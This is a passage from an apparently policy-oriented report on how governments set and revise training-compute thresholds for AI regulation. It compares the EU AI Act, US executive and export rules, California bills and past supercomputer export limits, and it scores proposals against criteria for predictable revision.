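In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. The note listed work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items the Commission had postponed or downgraded. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. In July, Parliament and the Council completed what the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls the first substantive amendment of the Act, but the consolidated text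 of *Article 51* still sets the threshold at 10^25.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the 18 November meeting of the AI Board, where member states discuss the Act, included a review of new technology, but it mentions no new threshold. The threshold apparently had not changed by late November 2026, 22 months after the French request. The newsletter also covers an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare about their compute, which any new threshold would need as much as the old one.

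### The American record

Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them "as needed on a regular basis". The 10^26 figure applied only until the Secretary had defined those conditions. The order gave no direction or criteria for the updates. Heim and Koessler wanted a review at least every couple of months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after President Biden signed it and before the Commerce Department had replaced the original figure.

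SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update its compute thresholds every year from 2027. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. Lowering the thresholds would have partly addressed that concern, but the bill's $100 million minimum training cost would still have excluded cheaper models.

California's SB 53 leaves it to the legislature to change the threshold that defines a frontier model, currently 10^26 operations. Each year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition. It must consider the views of the open-source community and whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them. This process is slower than agency rule-making, and legislators can ignore the recommendations, but it prevents an unelected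 board from changing the threshold on its own.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, so a strong open release would have shrunk the set of controlled models without any official changing the compute threshold. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

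No government appears to have lowered a training-compute threshold so far. This is only weak reassurance for open developers, because few thresholds have lasted long enough to be revised. The federal order and the export rule were both gone before their first update, and SB 53's first recommendations were not due until January 2027. Only the European threshold has faced sustained requests for a change, and the governments that want to help their own developers have asked to raise it.

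### Limits on computer speed

American controls on exporting fast computers have a longer history. From 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell a computer rated above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to a military buyer in countries such as China and Russia, or one rated above 7,000 million to a civilian buyer there. Successive administrations raised these limits as ordinary machines got faster. By January 2001 the limit was 85,000 million for both kinds of buyer, and a year later it was 190,000 million. The limit for military buyers thus rose 95-fold in six years, slightly more than doubling each year.

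A computer fast enough for a given weapons calculation in 1996 was still fast enough in 2002. Officials raised the limit mainly because such machines had become too common to control, and buyers could link several cheap computers into a powerful one. The limit therefore depended on what the government could enforce and what the country's manufacturers needed to sell. In 2002, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the administration had not adequately justified the latest increase.

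The parallel with training compute is incomplete. The old limits tried to stop buyers from obtaining a product, and became pointless once it was widely available. A reporting rule for AI developers can still work when chips are common, because it requires developers to report information. A ban on large training runs is closer to the old limits, since it fails when too many people own enough hardware to break it.

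The government can also tighten export limits, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 after Nvidia designed AI chips for China that stayed just inside the year-old limits. Officials wanted to keep China from training advanced models, and the new chips defeated that purpose. Better algorithms similarly weaken a compute threshold, even when nobody designs them to get around the law.

### Telling a correction from a moved goalpost

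Lowering a compute threshold in line with efficiency gains keeps the capability standard the same, while lowering it further makes the standard stricter. Developers need to be able to tell which has happened, which is possible only if legislators define the standard in terms of capabilities before anyone changes the threshold. For instance, legislators could specify that the threshold represents the performance, on named tests, of the best models trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2024. Without such a reference, a regulator can justify almost any change, as the two readings of Article 51(3) show.

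Regulators should also publish their measurements, including the range of uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, puts a year's efficiency gain at two- to sixfold. A regulator could halve the threshold based on the undisputed twofold gain alone. Any further cut would be a safety margin, which may be justified, especially for a ban, but officials should describe and defend it as one. They may have to withhold some tests for dangerous abilities, but outside reviewers could check those results.

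Officials should be able to raise the threshold as well as lower it. If they announce what evidence would lead them to raise it, developers have a reason to believe that changes follow the evidence. As long as they say so in advance, officials can still require stronger evidence for raising the threshold than for lowering it, because nobody can recall published model weights.

A change should apply only to training that starts after a stated date, to protect projects already under way. But algorithms keep improving during the notice period. If they improve threefold a year, the last run under the old threshold could have about 1.7 times the intended effective compute after six months' notice, and three times after a year's. Regulators who can't accept this could start with a threshold that is lower by the same factor. They would also need to set an expiry date for the exemption for earlier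 training, so that developers don't stockpile unpublished models.

Developers also need a right to show that a model above the threshold is harmless. The AI Act includes a version of this right, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that notification may be due before training is complete, so a company can begin making its case early. Proving that a model is harmless costs money that a volunteer project may not have, so the regulator could run a standard set of tests for free. The right is much weaker under a ban on training above the threshold, because nobody may train the model to test it. Developers could only offer evidence from smaller runs or apply for an exemption.

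The table applies these tests to the main proposals. The scores are this report's own judgements. "Open" means the answer depends on how officials carry out the rule.

| Proposal | Aim stated as a capability | Published evidence | Moves both ways | Future training only | Right to show a model harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's falling ceiling | No | No | No | Open | No |
| Fixed yearly formula | Yes | Partly | No | Open | Open |
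| Al Ramiah and colleagues' expert panel | Partly | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Partly | Open | Open | Open | Partly |
| One tenth of the largest run | No | Partly | No | Open | Open |
| SB 1047's original performance test | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Article 51(3) of the AI Act | Partly | Open | Yes | Open | Yes |

SB 1047's test had the clearest aim but named no benchmarks, so developers could not check whether their models met it. Article 51(3) does best overall because the Commission can move the threshold in either direction and a provider can contest the result. The Commission could meet the remaining criteria without amending the Act, because Article 51(3) also lets it add benchmarks and indicators. It could name a reference level of capability in a delegated act, publish the measurements behind the new threshold and apply it only to later training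 runs.

Yudkowsky's ceiling scores worst on the tests, but he is open about how it would move. He wants to stop large training runs for decades and calls for a limit that only falls. The tests measure whether developers can rely on a stated standard, and a government that wants no large training runs has no such standard to offer them.
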